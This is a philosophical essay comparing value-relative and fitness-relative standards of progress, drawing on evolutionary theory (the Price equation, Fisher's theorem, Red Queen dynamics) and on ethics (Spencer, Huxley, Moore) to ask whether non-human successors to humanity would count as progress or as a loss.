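# Progress by human values or by evolutionary fitness, and whether non-human successors would be a loss

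## Two ways to say that something has improved

Progress is change for the better. People speak of progress in medicine, in law and in a child's reading, and since the nineteenth century they have also spoken of it in the history of life, where the word can have a second meaning. By the value-relative standard, a change is an improvement if it brings more of what people value, or would value on reflection; by the fitness-relative standard, it is an improvement if the thing that changed now survives and multiplies better than before. The two standards often agree, because people value food, health and safety, which also help them survive and multiply.

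The choice of standard matters most when thinking about the far future. Humanity may one day give way to heavily altered descendants, minds copied from human brains into computers, or minds that engineers build from scratch. These successors might outlast and outnumber humans by a wide margin. Whether that would be progress depends on the standard, and someone could accept that it was progress and still think that something worth keeping had been lost.

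Finland does well by human values but poorly by evolutionary fitness. It came first in the 2026 World Happiness Report, for the ninth year in a row, according to Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change*. The ranking averages three years of answers from people asked to rate their lives from zero, the worst possible life, to ten, the best possible. Finland scored 7.764, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* (2026). But Finns are having too few children to replace themselves. Statistics Finland's *Births 2025* puts the total fertility rate (the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates held throughout her life) at 1.30. That was up from 1.25 the year before, which Statistics Finland's *Births 2024* reports as the lowest since the figures began in 1776. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1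 children per woman to hold its size, the "replacement level" used in Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* Finland had 13,195 more deaths than births in 2025, and its population grew only because more people moved in than left, according to Statistics Finland's *Preliminary population statistics 2025, December*.

No country does better than Finland by its people's own ratings of their lives, but Somalia and Chad, at 5.9 children per woman, have far higher fertility. United Nations figures in N-IUSSP's *Total fertility by gross national income (GNI) per capita* show that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's population, were below 2.1 children per woman in 2024. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking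 World* (2026) that humanity as a whole is probably below replacement for the first time. They conjecture that the cause is modernity, which makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy.

The ladder score in this example leaves out much that people value, and the national birth rate is a poor measure of fitness, which is a comparison between types within a population over more than one generation. Differences within Finland are closer to differences in fitness. The recent fertility rate was 3.64 in the small municipality of Luoto and 1.03 in the city of Turku. If whatever leads to large families in Luoto passes from parents to children, it is better by the fitness-relative standard, whether or not people in Luoto are happier than people in Turku.

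### A direction and a standard

The evolutionary geneticist Francisco Ayala, who wrote about progress from the 1970s onward, tried to define how progress differs from mere change. As Moya and Latorre (2024) present it in *Francisco J. Ayala*, his definition of progress is a systematic change in some characteristic along an evolutionary sequence, with later members showing an improvement over earlier ones. Change alone is not progress because it may have no direction, and evolution is only prolonged change. A trend has a direction, but not necessarily toward improvement. *Science and Progress* (Caruana, 2002) gives the example of entropy, which always increases in a closed system.

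The philosopher Elliott Sober put the point as a formula, "progress = directional change + values", which Desmond quotes in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*. Measurement can establish directional change. Fossils, for example, can show whether bodies grew larger over a given period, but they can't show that larger is better.

Ayala's definition uses "better" in a non-moral sense, as when a burglar gets better at burglary. He suggested that later organisms might be better in being more efficient (by which he meant fitter), more abundant or more complex. The choice among such criteria can reverse a ranking. In the standard example, given by Caruana, humans rank highest in the ability to gather and process information about their surroundings. But bacteria are more self-sufficient, because they can synthesise all their own components and draw energy from inorganic compounds,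 while humans must eat other organisms. People who agree on all these facts can still rank humans and bacteria differently.

Caruana also considers the proposal that progress is simply an increase in the amount and variety of living matter. He rejects it because it would make human overpopulation count as progress, which it plainly is not. This argument is persuasive to anyone who already judges by human values. A defender of the fitness-relative standard could answer that overpopulation is still growth and that our discomfort with it is irrelevant. The example therefore shows which standard most of us hold, but doesn't prove that we ought to hold it.

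Some philosophers dispute that the values in Sober's formula must be human ones. Desmond argues that where selection involves competition or produces adaptation, its outcomes are "better" in a sense that makes no reference to human preferences, because they compete better or fit their environment better. De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, defends a notion of "organic value" that would allow talk of real improvement in living things. Both keep the second term of the formula, the values, but draw those values from biology.

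### Six sources for the standard

In *Evolutionary Success*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2023) argues that calling something a success always relies on one of six sources of value: God, nature, reason, the individual, culture or human nature. He takes this list from the political philosopher Robert McShea and goes through it looking for a source that investigators could know and that would be stable across people and over time.

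God's preferences fail that test because nobody has a reliable way of learning them. Reason fails because, as the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued, no set of facts logically entails that anything is good. Nature, taken literally, has no preferences to consult, since everything that happens is equally natural. Even if nature did prize complexity, McShea adds, people could still prize simplicity. An individual's preferences bind only that individual and may reverse in five minutes. A culture's preferences are steadier, but scholars who equated success with technology would have no reply to a culture that prized simplicity and saw their tools as a failure.

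These dismissals are quick, as McShea admits for God, reason and nature. A paragraph of Hume will not persuade a follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that reason by itself yields moral requirements. But McShea does establish the narrower, still useful point that there are few possible sources for a shared, stable measure of a species' success.

McShea keeps human nature as the basis for judging success, meaning the wants, preferences and cares that people broadly share. Cultures differ greatly in what they say and do, but he thinks much of the difference lies in how people understand a situation and rather little in how they feel once they understand it. A foreigner who sees a crowd salute a flag may think it a fuss over a piece of cloth, but still knows how it feels to share a heritage and a purpose. Success is then whatever humans generally approve of, and proposals stand a better chance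 if they appeal to something as widely shared as health rather than to something like income. He concedes that the shared preferences are very hard to identify, and to weigh when they conflict.

Nature does not value anything, but McShea also allows a metaphorical sense in which it "values" whatever the evolutionary process promotes over other things. In this sense it is harmless to say that nature "values" entropy, because it means only that natural processes keep producing more of it. Fitness is only one candidate for what nature "values". McShea lists some twenty variables for which biologists have proposed a long-run trend, including body size, intelligence, ecological dominance and diversity. He argues that diversity and complexity tend to rise even without selection, because accidents accumulate. The fitness-relative standard is therefore one of many that can be drawn from evolution,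 and the others may conflict with it. For example, a species' complexity may make it prone to extinction.

A species can succeed by one of the two remaining standards and fail by the other. Suppose a species wipes out its competitors, exhausts its surroundings and still finds a way to expand. It succeeds by nature's standard, which is whatever the process promotes, but most people would hesitate to call it a success. McShea warns that success by nature's standard could be miserable. He sees no contradiction between the two judgments and no way, even in principle, to settle which is the real one.

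The mistake is to switch from one standard to the other in the middle of an argument. His example is population. An author sets out to show that humanity has succeeded, takes population growth as the measure, and finds that population rose through most of history. The author then counts modern efforts at population control as success too, because the measure has changed from growth to plentiful resources and happiness. Either measure could support an argument, but switching between them guarantees that any outcome will count as success.

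Victorian eugenicists made the same slide, with far worse consequences. Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in the introduction to *Human Success*, recall that nineteenth-century thinkers saw the poor having more children than the rich. Measured by offspring, the poor were more successful. The eugenicists called this a distortion of natural selection and a degradation of the species, and they proposed to correct it by controlling who had children. They appealed to natural selection for authority, but their ranking of people did not come from it.

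McShea's human-nature basis is relative to a species, a weakness that he treats as minor but that matters more when we consider successors to humanity. He remarks that if black widow spiders could make value judgements and speak, they would disagree with us about how to treat mates, and no principle would settle the dispute. He sets the worry aside because humans are, so far as anyone knows, the only species able to take part in such a discussion. But beings that replaced humanity might well be able to take part too, and they might approve of themselves.

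### Fitness, successors and replacement

The fitness of a type is its expected contribution to later generations, in a given environment and over a given period. This is more precise than "survives and multiplies", which is too loose for what follows. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually had, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition, as Ramsey and Pence explain in *Fitness*. That definition would also leave no room for luck. If a boot crushes one of two identical seeds, the survivor is luckier but no fitter. On the interpretation that Ramsey and Pence place at the centre of the debate, fitness is a disposition, like the solubility of a grain of salt that may never touch water. The next section discusses how to express fitness as a number.

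The environment and the period belong in the definition because changing either can change the answer. In *Human Success*, a review of the same volume, Buskell notes that biologists may measure success by reproduction or by how long a lineage lasts, and horseshoe crabs do remarkably well for how long they have lasted. Whether *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, did better than *Homo sapiens* depends on when the comparison ends. *Homo erectus* lasted two million years, which *Homo sapiens* has yet to do, though *sapiens* has reached much higher population densities.

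A successor is any agent or population that comes to hold the place humanity now holds, whether or not it descends from humans. Altered descendants would come from people by ordinary or assisted reproduction, after so much genetic or technological change that they might no longer count as human. An uploaded mind would be a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. An artificial mind would not be copied from a particular person, although its makers might train it on human writings or give it human aims. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, an uploaded mind that edits itself for a thousand years may end up with less in common with its original than some artificial minds have with their makers.

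Replacement means that successors exist and humans do not. (Demographers use "replacement level" for something else, the birth rate at which a human population renews itself.) If humans live alongside artificial minds, they have not been replaced, and if they die out and leave no successors, they have gone extinct without being replaced. Replacement could happen by force, if successors kill people or take what people need to live. It could happen gradually, if people have fewer children or are outcompeted until none are left. People could also choose it, by altering their children, uploading themselves, or deciding to leave the world to other minds. Any of these routes could lead to any kind of successor, and the route itself matters morally, since a massacre is wrong whatever comes after it.

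### Three questions that run together

People arguing about successors often answer one of three questions and treat that as an answer to another. The questions are whether the successors would be fitter than humans, whether the world would be better with them than with humanity, and whether something valuable for its own sake would be lost, even if the gains outweighed the loss.

If successors replaced humans, that would not show that they were fitter, because humans might vanish, like the crushed seed, through an accident unrelated to how well they competed. Nor would it show that the successors were better. Desmond and Ramsey note that older textbooks divided the past into an Age of Reptiles and an Age of Mammals, and that when one dominant group follows another, it is easy, but not valid, to infer that the later group is more dominant than the earlier. Concluding that the later group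 is also better takes a further step. Even a better world can contain a real loss. For example, a city may be right to pull down its medieval quarter to house thousands of families, but it still loses the quarter.

The table gives an imagined case for each combination of answers. Readers may disagree with some of the verdicts in the last two columns, since theories of value differ on them.

| Imagined successors | Fitter than humans? | A better world? | Something lost? |
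|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial minds that copy themselves cheaply and live happier lives than people; human ways of life die out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disease-resistant descendants who keep every human good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machines without any experiences that outcompete people for land and energy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fertile descendants who keep every human good and also breed vast numbers of suffering animals | Yes | No | No |
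| Kinder, happier artificial minds that seldom copy themselves; human ways of life die out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kinder, happier descendants who keep every human good and have few children | No | Yes | No |
| Machines without any experiences that break down soon after the last human dies | No | No | Yes |
| Descendants of low fertility who keep every human good and also breed vast numbers of suffering animals | No | No | No |

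The lower half may look odd because it covers successors that replaced humans despite being less fit. This could happen if people chose them or if they survived a disaster that humans did not, but not if they had to out-multiply humans in fair competition. How long they would last afterward is a separate question.

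## What fitness measures, and whether it ever gives a scale of progress

A standard of progress has to compare things that existed at different times. We can say that modern ships are faster than those of 1800 because speed is the same quantity in both cases. Fitness is harder to compare across time because of what it measures.

### The Price equation

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 centimetres tall and half are 20. Each short plant leaves one seedling and each tall plant leaves three. If seedlings grew to their parents' height, the average would rise from 15 to 17.5 centimetres, because three-quarters of the new plants would have tall parents. But if the soil has become poorer and every seedling grows to 1 centimetre shorter than its parent, the average rises only to 16.5.

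The Price equation splits any change in an average in this way. The geneticist George Price announced the approach in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), and biologists usually write the result as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The letter z stands for the trait, here height, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, w, is the number of offspring, and w̄ is average fitness, which is 2 in the field. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer. Dividing it by average fitness gives the part of the change due to selection, which is 2.5 centimetres. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent and its own offspring, and E means an average over all parents. This term is minus 1 centimetre and covers everything other than selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection.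 IV. The Price equation*, includes even events such as a lightning strike or the appearance of a new food.

In the equation, w is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, so the crushed seed from the previous section has a w of zero. To get fitness as an expected contribution, one has to average w over enough individuals of a type for luck to cancel out.

Some biologists think the Price equation achieves very little. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Steven Frank agrees that it is only an identity, but values it for separating selection from everything else. The equation can't show a direction of progress, because it holds for every population, including one on its way to extinction.

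### Fisher's theorem and what it leaves out

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which measures how much individuals differ and is never negative, so the selection term for fitness can't be negative either. This is close to the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher counted only the differences in fitness that genes pass on, taking each gene at its average effect in the current population. In his theorem, the rise in average fitness due to natural selection equals this genetic variance in fitness.

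Fisher compared this result to the second law of thermodynamics. For decades most geneticists took it to mean that average fitness never falls, and when they found simple models in which average fitness does fall, many concluded that the theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that they had misread it. Fisher was describing only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes. Selection improves a species' fitness for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier", and those conditions have already changed. Price thought average fitness about as likely to fall under natural selection as to rise.

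Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, splits the change in fitness into two parts. The first is how much better the new population does than the old one when both are in the old environment. Fisher's theorem covers this gain. The second is the change in the new population's fitness when it moves from the old environment to the new one. This is usually a loss, which Fisher called the deterioration of the environment.

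"Environment" here includes rival species, other members of the same species and the mix of genes in the population, as well as climate and food, so selection changes the environment whenever it spreads a gene. Fisher expected the loss of fitness from environmental change roughly to cancel the gain from selection. Over long periods, a population's average growth has to stay near zero, because the population would overrun the world if growth stayed above zero and die out if it stayed below.

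Biologists still disagree about the theorem's importance. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* describes a consensus among mathematical population geneticists that the theorem is true but that nobody has found its biological significance, mainly because it covers only part of the change in fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, considers this a strength because the theorem isolates the part of evolution that makes organisms look designed. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, sees no resolution to the disagreement between people who find it misleading to isolate one force and people who find it useful. None of the three papers holds that total fitness must rise, which a scale of progress would require.

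### Selection that lowers average fitness

A small invented population shows how far the two parts can diverge. Its members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability p, and so can expect 3p offspring. A defector can expect 5p from meetings with cooperators and 1 − p from meetings with other defectors, which adds up to 1 + 4p. Defectors are therefore ahead by 1 + p, whatever the value of p, and their share always grows. Average fitness is

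p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

which falls from 3 to 1 as the defectors take over.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

When half the population are cooperators, their share drops to a third after one generation. If each type had kept its old fitness, average fitness would have risen from 2.25 to 2.5. This gain from selection of 0.25 is exactly what Fisher's theorem gives (in generational form, the variance in fitness divided by its average). But everyone now meets more defectors, so a cooperator's fitness drops from 1.5 to 1 and a defector's from 3 to about 2.33. That takes 0.61 off the average, which ends up at 1.89. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has fewer than 1 per cent after eight generations, even though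 the gain from selection is positive in every generation.

The loss matters even in a crowded world. No population can treble every generation for long, so once space runs out, both cooperators and defectors will only replace themselves. But if a disease killed a tenth of each generation before it bred, cooperators would recover easily, while the population of defectors would shrink because they only just replace themselves even in good conditions.

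Gardner describes the same pattern with selfishness. A population of selfless individuals would have higher average fitness, but evolution moves away from it because selfish individuals do better than their neighbours in any mixed population. He concludes that average fitness is a poor guide to the direction of evolution, and that selection tends to maximise the fitness of individuals.

This result depends on random meetings. Suppose individuals meet their own type in a fraction r of encounters, perhaps because relatives live close together, and meet at random in the rest. If r is above one half, cooperators do better at every value of p, and selection raises average fitness from 1 towards 3. Gardner handles such cases with "inclusive fitness", which credits individuals with their effects on others, weighted by relatedness. Selection can therefore raise or lower average fitness, depending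 on who meets whom.

### Better competitors that are no better off

Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, imagines a student who learns that selection improves fitness and that fitness means population growth. The student would have to infer that sharks and ginkgoes multiplied very slowly in the Triassic, over 200 million years ago, which no biologist believes.

Her main example is a laboratory experiment that had followed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* for 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. The researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh food every day and regularly freeze samples. When they thaw an ancestor and grow it with its descendants, the descendants outcompete it. In 2021 Wikipedia reported that after 20,000 generations the populations grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestral strain. But the study it cited found that the evolved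 bacteria outnumbered the ancestor only when the two shared a flask, and yielded fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew alone.

Kokko then works through a made-up case in which the population can never exceed two million. An ancestral type and a type that is 70 per cent fitter start with a million individuals each. By the end of the trial, the ancestral type has fallen to 740,740 and the fitter type has risen to 1,259,260. Once the ancestral type is gone, each remaining individual leaves one descendant on average, because there is no room for more. Someone measuring average fitness at that point would get 1, the same as before the fitter type appeared.

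Some contests leave the whole population worse off. Trees spend energy on tall trunks to avoid each other's shade, but the forest receives no more sunlight than a low mat of plants would, and the mat could turn more of that light into seeds. Farmers have raised yields by breeding shorter crops, which reverses the effect of the contest. Kokko adds that large horns appear to increase the risk of extinction in cattle and their relatives.

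The same thing happens between species. *Host–parasite coevolution* notes that Fisher thought evolution in "associated organisms", such as parasites, probably mattered more than changes in climate. The biologist Leigh Van Valen developed this idea into a general hypothesis in 1973. He plotted how long groups of related species had lasted in the fossil record and found that, within a broad category of organisms, an old group was about as likely to die out in the next million years as a young one. If lineages were steadily getting better at surviving, the old ones should have been safer. Van Valen proposed that each species' improvement worsens conditions for the others. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Later studies have found groups in which age does make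 a difference, so the pattern is not a strict law, but it still counts against the expectation that survival improves with evolutionary time.

Contests between descendants and their ancestors, like the one the *E. coli* won, can rank a single lineage only if winning is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It isn't always. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (2020), Sean Buskirk, Alecia Rokes and Gregory Lang followed yeast for 1,000 generations and found a late type that lost to the original ancestor, even though each step leading to it had been an improvement on the one before. The ancestor carried a virus that made it produce a poison and also protected it from that poison. Its descendants first lost the poison and later the protection, which did no harm while none of the yeast around them made the poison. When the researchers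 put the latest yeast in with the ancestor, the ancestor poisoned it.

### The dispute over long-term trends

If fitness is too specific to a particular time to give a scale of progress, a trait that selection steadily favours might give one. Complexity is the usual candidate, since life began as single cells and now includes elephants.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould rejected this for two reasons, which Desmond reconstructs. First, selection fits organisms to local conditions, which change in no consistent direction over geological time. A woolly mammoth was better suited to the cold than an elephant is, but it was not a better elephant in general. Second, Gould argued that complexity would have increased even if selection had never favoured it, because life started about as simple as life can be. Suppose many lineages start at this minimum and take a hundred steps, each equally likely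 to increase or decrease complexity, except that a lineage at the minimum can only become more complex. They end about eight steps above the minimum on average, and a few get much further, without any selection for complexity.

Daniel McShea gave biologists two terms for testing this. In a passive trend, increases and decreases within lineages are equally common, and the overall rise occurs because lineages spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, increases are more common. The terms describe statistical patterns, and Desmond warns against inferring causes from them. A driven trend may result from how bodies develop rather than selection, and selection can operate in a passive one.

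There is little evidence for a general upward drive. McShea lists about twenty variables but counts only three for which anyone has measured a trend across all life over its whole history: body size, the rate at which organisms use energy relative to their mass, and hierarchy, meaning the number of levels of parts within parts. Fitness, in the sense of resistance to extinction, is on the list but is not one of the three. Desmond, who wants to defend a kind of evolutionary progress, accepts that McShea's studies found no evidence of a driven trend at the largest scale, though the question remains open for hierarchy.

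Trends also depend on which trait and which group one examines. The maximum number of cell types in an animal has risen over the history of animals, while the number of skull bones in vertebrates has tended to fall. Hierarchy has not risen since bryozoans, which are small colonial sea animals, evolved highly integrated colonies about 480 million years ago. McShea notes that a rising maximum is weak evidence, because the most extreme group tends to become more extreme by chance as the number of groups grows.

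McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon propose a "zero-force evolutionary law", by which diversity and complexity tend to increase whenever selection and other constraints are absent. The pickets of a new fence look alike, but after some years of weather and accidents they differ. Repeated parts of an organism also drift apart unless something keeps them the same, and McShea and Brandon count this differentiation as complexity. So complexity could tend to increase, which Gould denied, without any connection to fitness. A tendency also need not produce a trend. McShea compares it to leaning against a house, which pushes the house without moving it.

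Richard Dawkins answered Gould in "Human Chauvinism", a 1997 review of Gould's book. He thought Gould had made his case too easy by measuring progress by complexity, and proposed defining it instead as a lineage's cumulative improvement in adaptation to its own way of life. The best examples are arms races. Faster predators leave only the faster prey alive to breed, which favours still faster predators, and over many generations both sides accumulate elaborate adaptations that no single step could have produced. By this definition, adaptive evolution is thoroughly progressive.

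Dawkins is right that selection accumulates good design, and Gould's random walk does not explain the eye. But this is progress in equipment, which may not bring more success. If predators and prey both get faster, the predators may catch prey only as often as before, just as trees that all grow taller gain no light. An arms race also does not rank the lineages outside it. A falcon's eyesight and a bat's hearing have both improved for their own purposes, but neither improvement makes one animal fitter than the other.

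Desmond agrees with Gould that selection offers no rationale for this kind of adaptive progress, since its winners are superior only in one environment and environments change. But he disputes Gould's claim that selection is unnecessary for explaining trends. The random walk explanation assumes that conditions favouring, say, larger bodies have been exactly as common as conditions favouring smaller ones. Nobody knows whether this is true, and Desmond considers it as speculative as the opposite claim that size is always an advantage. He also doubts that lineages could change so much by chance. A thousand genes with two variants each allow more than 10^300 combinations, and random sampling would hardly ever produce a more complex body. Selection must therefore direct some of the change, even if the large-scale result resembles a random walk.

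Desmond's own proposal starts from the variety of environments, which Gould took to rule out any direction. Conditions vary in time and space, and an organism that can exploit a pattern of variation gains access to resources that others miss. Migratory birds, for example, can avoid competing with resident birds by feeding on seasonal gluts too large for the residents to finish. Living things also keep creating new opportunities, since one microbe's waste is food for another and every organism is potential prey. Desmond therefore expects life to exploit more and more of the variation around it, a pattern he calls "unfolding".

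This gives selection a direction, but only a partial ranking. Desmond places octopuses and squid above clams and mussels because they see sharper images and respond to textures and sounds that the shellfish miss. He does not think anyone can rank a deep-sea anglerfish against a mole, because they respond to quite different things. He also leaves testing for later, since it would need a measurable stand-in such as body size. Another gap in the argument is that unused opportunities guarantee only room for an increase, since lineages might lose old abilities as fast as they gain new ones.

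Even if the trend is real, it is not a trend in fitness. The migrant is not fitter than the resident, since it migrated to avoid competing. Desmond himself notes that sloths make up a quarter of the mammal biomass in some jungles by saving energy, and that tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, live in every ecosystem by enduring changes rather than exploiting them.

### Fitter where, for whom and for how long

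Even when two types live side by side, which one is fitter can depend on crowding. Suppose one type has 2 offspring at age one, the other has 3 at age two, and each dies after breeding. With plenty of room, an early breeder has 4 descendants after two years and a late breeder has 3, so the early breeders spread. In a full habitat, suppose crowding kills the same fraction of each type's young. Once the late breeders are only replacing themselves, with 1 in 3 offspring surviving, the early breeders average two-thirds of a surviving offspring each and die out. Kokko credits Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann with the general result that whether biologists should measure fitness by lifetime offspring or by growth rate depends on how crowding limits the population.

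Calling something "fitter" is therefore incomplete unless we also state the environment, the lineage and the period. The evolved *E. coli* are fitter than their ancestor when the two compete for the experiment's food in a shared flask over a short trial. Individual defectors are fitter than cooperators in a randomly mixing population, but a population made up entirely of defectors recovers more slowly from a disaster. The late yeast was fitter than its immediate predecessors as long as the poisoner was absent.

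No one can say that successors would be fitter than humans without the same details. Uploaded minds that could copy themselves in an hour would multiply faster than people while computers and electricity were plentiful, but a few thousand farmers would be fitter than all the uploaded minds if the power stations failed permanently.

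## Whether being fitter makes anything better

Suppose someone supplies those details and shows that, in a stated environment and over a stated period, some kind of successor would be fitter than humans. To conclude that the successors would also be better takes one more premise:

1. The successors are fitter than humans.
2. Whatever is fitter is better.
3. Therefore the successors are better than humans.

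The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on the premise that whatever is fitter is better. A defender could mean that "better" just means "fitter". Or they could mean that the two words differ in meaning but goodness turns out to be fitness, as lightning turned out to be an electric discharge. A more modest defender could treat fitness as a sign of goodness, because fitter things usually have more of something else worth having, such as happiness.

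### Spencer's argument from pleasure

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), came close to saying openly that more evolved conduct is better conduct. He defined conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, and thought that it evolves as the adjustments improve. An infusorium, a microscopic water creature, swims about at random and survives only as long as it happens to meet food and avoid predators. Higher animals are better at feeding themselves and raising their young. People in a peaceful society can also pursue their ends without thwarting their neighbours, and can even help them. Spencer then looked at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts, a good mother looks after her children's health, and a good neighbour makes other people's lives easier. He concluded that the conduct people call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

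By "more evolved", Spencer did not mean "fitter". He considered the hawk's conduct imperfectly evolved because the hawk can raise its brood only by killing small birds. A biologist measuring the hawk's fitness would not count those killings against it. Spencer had already included peace and mutual aid in his account of the most evolved conduct, so it is not very surprising that he found such conduct good.

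Spencer also saw that the longer and fuller lives produced by more evolved conduct are an improvement only if life is worth living. A pessimist who thinks life is a misfortune should condemn whatever prolongs it. Spencer believed that optimists and pessimists judge life by the same test, whether it brings more pleasure than pain. His full argument is that more evolved conduct produces more life, that life brings more pleasure than pain, and that pleasure is what makes anything good.

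Natural selection does not guarantee that animals will feel more pleasure than suffering. Fitness in the Price equation is measured by number of offspring, and an animal that feeds and breeds out of hunger and fear can leave as many as one that enjoys itself.

The argument fails even if life brings a surplus of pleasure, as the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). A small amount of intensely happy life may contain more pleasure than a large amount of life barely worth living. Suppose one population has 100 people, each with a surplus of 50 units of pleasure, and another has 1,000 people, each with a surplus of 1. The larger population has ten times as much life but a fifth of the pleasure, so anyone who thinks that only pleasure is good must prefer the smaller one. If Spencer preferred the larger one, he must have thought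 that the quantity of life was good in itself, and he gave no argument for that. Anyone who expects successors to be an improvement because there would be so many of them faces the same problem.

### T. H. Huxley's refusal

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Charles Darwin's most prominent defender, rejected the step from fitter to better in "Evolution and Ethics", his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. This surprised his audience. Andrew Seth wrote in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that the conclusion looked like a recantation, coming from the "pioneer and prophet" of evolution. Spencer and the critic Leslie Stephen both published replies.

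Huxley blamed some of the confusion on Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" suggests "best", which has moral connotations, but which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, but few people would think the vegetation had improved.

Other writers hoped to support morality by showing that moral feelings had evolved. Huxley thought they were probably right about the history. But he argued that immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does. He expected that biologists would one day also explain the sense of beauty, and that their explanation would not make anything look more or less beautiful.

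Huxley went further and argued that social progress means checking the "cosmic process" of struggle and replacing it with an "ethical process", which aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Ruthlessness and cunning had served early humans well, but civilised people punish many of the acts they lead to as crimes. He held that good conduct is in every respect opposed to the conduct that wins the struggle for existence.

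This goes too far. In the previous section's example, cooperators outbreed defectors if each type meets its own kind often enough, and Huxley himself said that living in groups had been an immense advantage to countless species. In a note to the lecture he conceded that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution. He compared it to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the machine even though it limits the speed. The comparison explains how evolution could produce something that opposes it. But if evolution produced both the engine and the governor, people can't decide which to side with by appealing to evolution. Resisting selection is no better a standard than obeying it, since universal celibacy would be complete resistance.

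Only the lecture's more modest point still holds, which is that a trait's history or success does not by itself show that the trait is good.

### Is, ought and the open question

David Hume had given the general reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), which is that a conclusion about what ought to happen does not follow from premises that only describe what does happen. He noticed that moral writers shift from describing what is the case to telling readers what they ought to do, without explaining the change.

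People get from facts to an "ought" every day by adding a premise about value. "This drug kills patients" does not entail that doctors ought not to prescribe it, but it does if we add that doctors ought not to kill patients. "Whatever is fitter is better" would likewise take us from fitness to value if it were true. Hume's point is that biology can't establish this premise without some other judgement about value, not that such premises are false or doubtful.

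*Science and Ethics*, a chapter from a series of Gifford lectures (on religion and philosophy, given at Scottish universities), describes one kind of "ought" that science can supply. Someone who already has a goal ought, in a technical sense, to use the most effective means of reaching it. If people want their descendants to last a million years, biologists may be able to tell them how. Whether they should want this, and whether the means are acceptable, are separate questions.

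Moore's main complaint about Spencer was that he had moved from "more evolved" to "better" without noticing the difference. Spencer argued for two chapters that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved, and then said that they had gained "ethical sanction" in proportion. Moore allowed that more evolved conduct might be better, but said Spencer had left out the most essential step in proving it. He suspected Spencer was half-consciously treating "better" as if it meant "more evolved". Moore called this kind of mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

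His general argument against such definitions is the open question argument. It applies to any natural property, meaning roughly one that scientists could study, such as being pleasant. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as silly as asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But it is a sensible question, and people disagree about the answer. Likewise, someone who knows that one type is fitter than another can still wonder whether it is better, so "better" does not mean "fitter".

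The argument does not show that goodness and fitness are different things. Before chemists worked out the composition of water, someone who understood the word "water" could still have wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Philosophers who hold that goodness is a natural property can therefore accept that the question is open and say that the answer has to be discovered.

Anyone who claims that goodness is fitness, as water is H₂O, still has to show it. Chemists could show that being H₂O explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Someone who identifies goodness with human flourishing can at least explain why we call health and friendship good and torture bad. Fitness explains these judgments badly. If goodness were fitness, the early breeders in the previous section would have been the better type until the habitat filled up and the worse type afterwards, even if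 they lived the same way throughout. Defectors would have been better than the cooperators they displaced, although by the end everyone was leaving fewer offspring.

### Julian Huxley and the direction of evolution

Fifty years after T. H. Huxley's lecture, his grandson Julian, also a biologist, gave a Romanes Lecture, "Evolutionary Ethics", in which he tried to restore the link between evolution and ethics that his grandfather had rejected. Both lectures appear in *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947).

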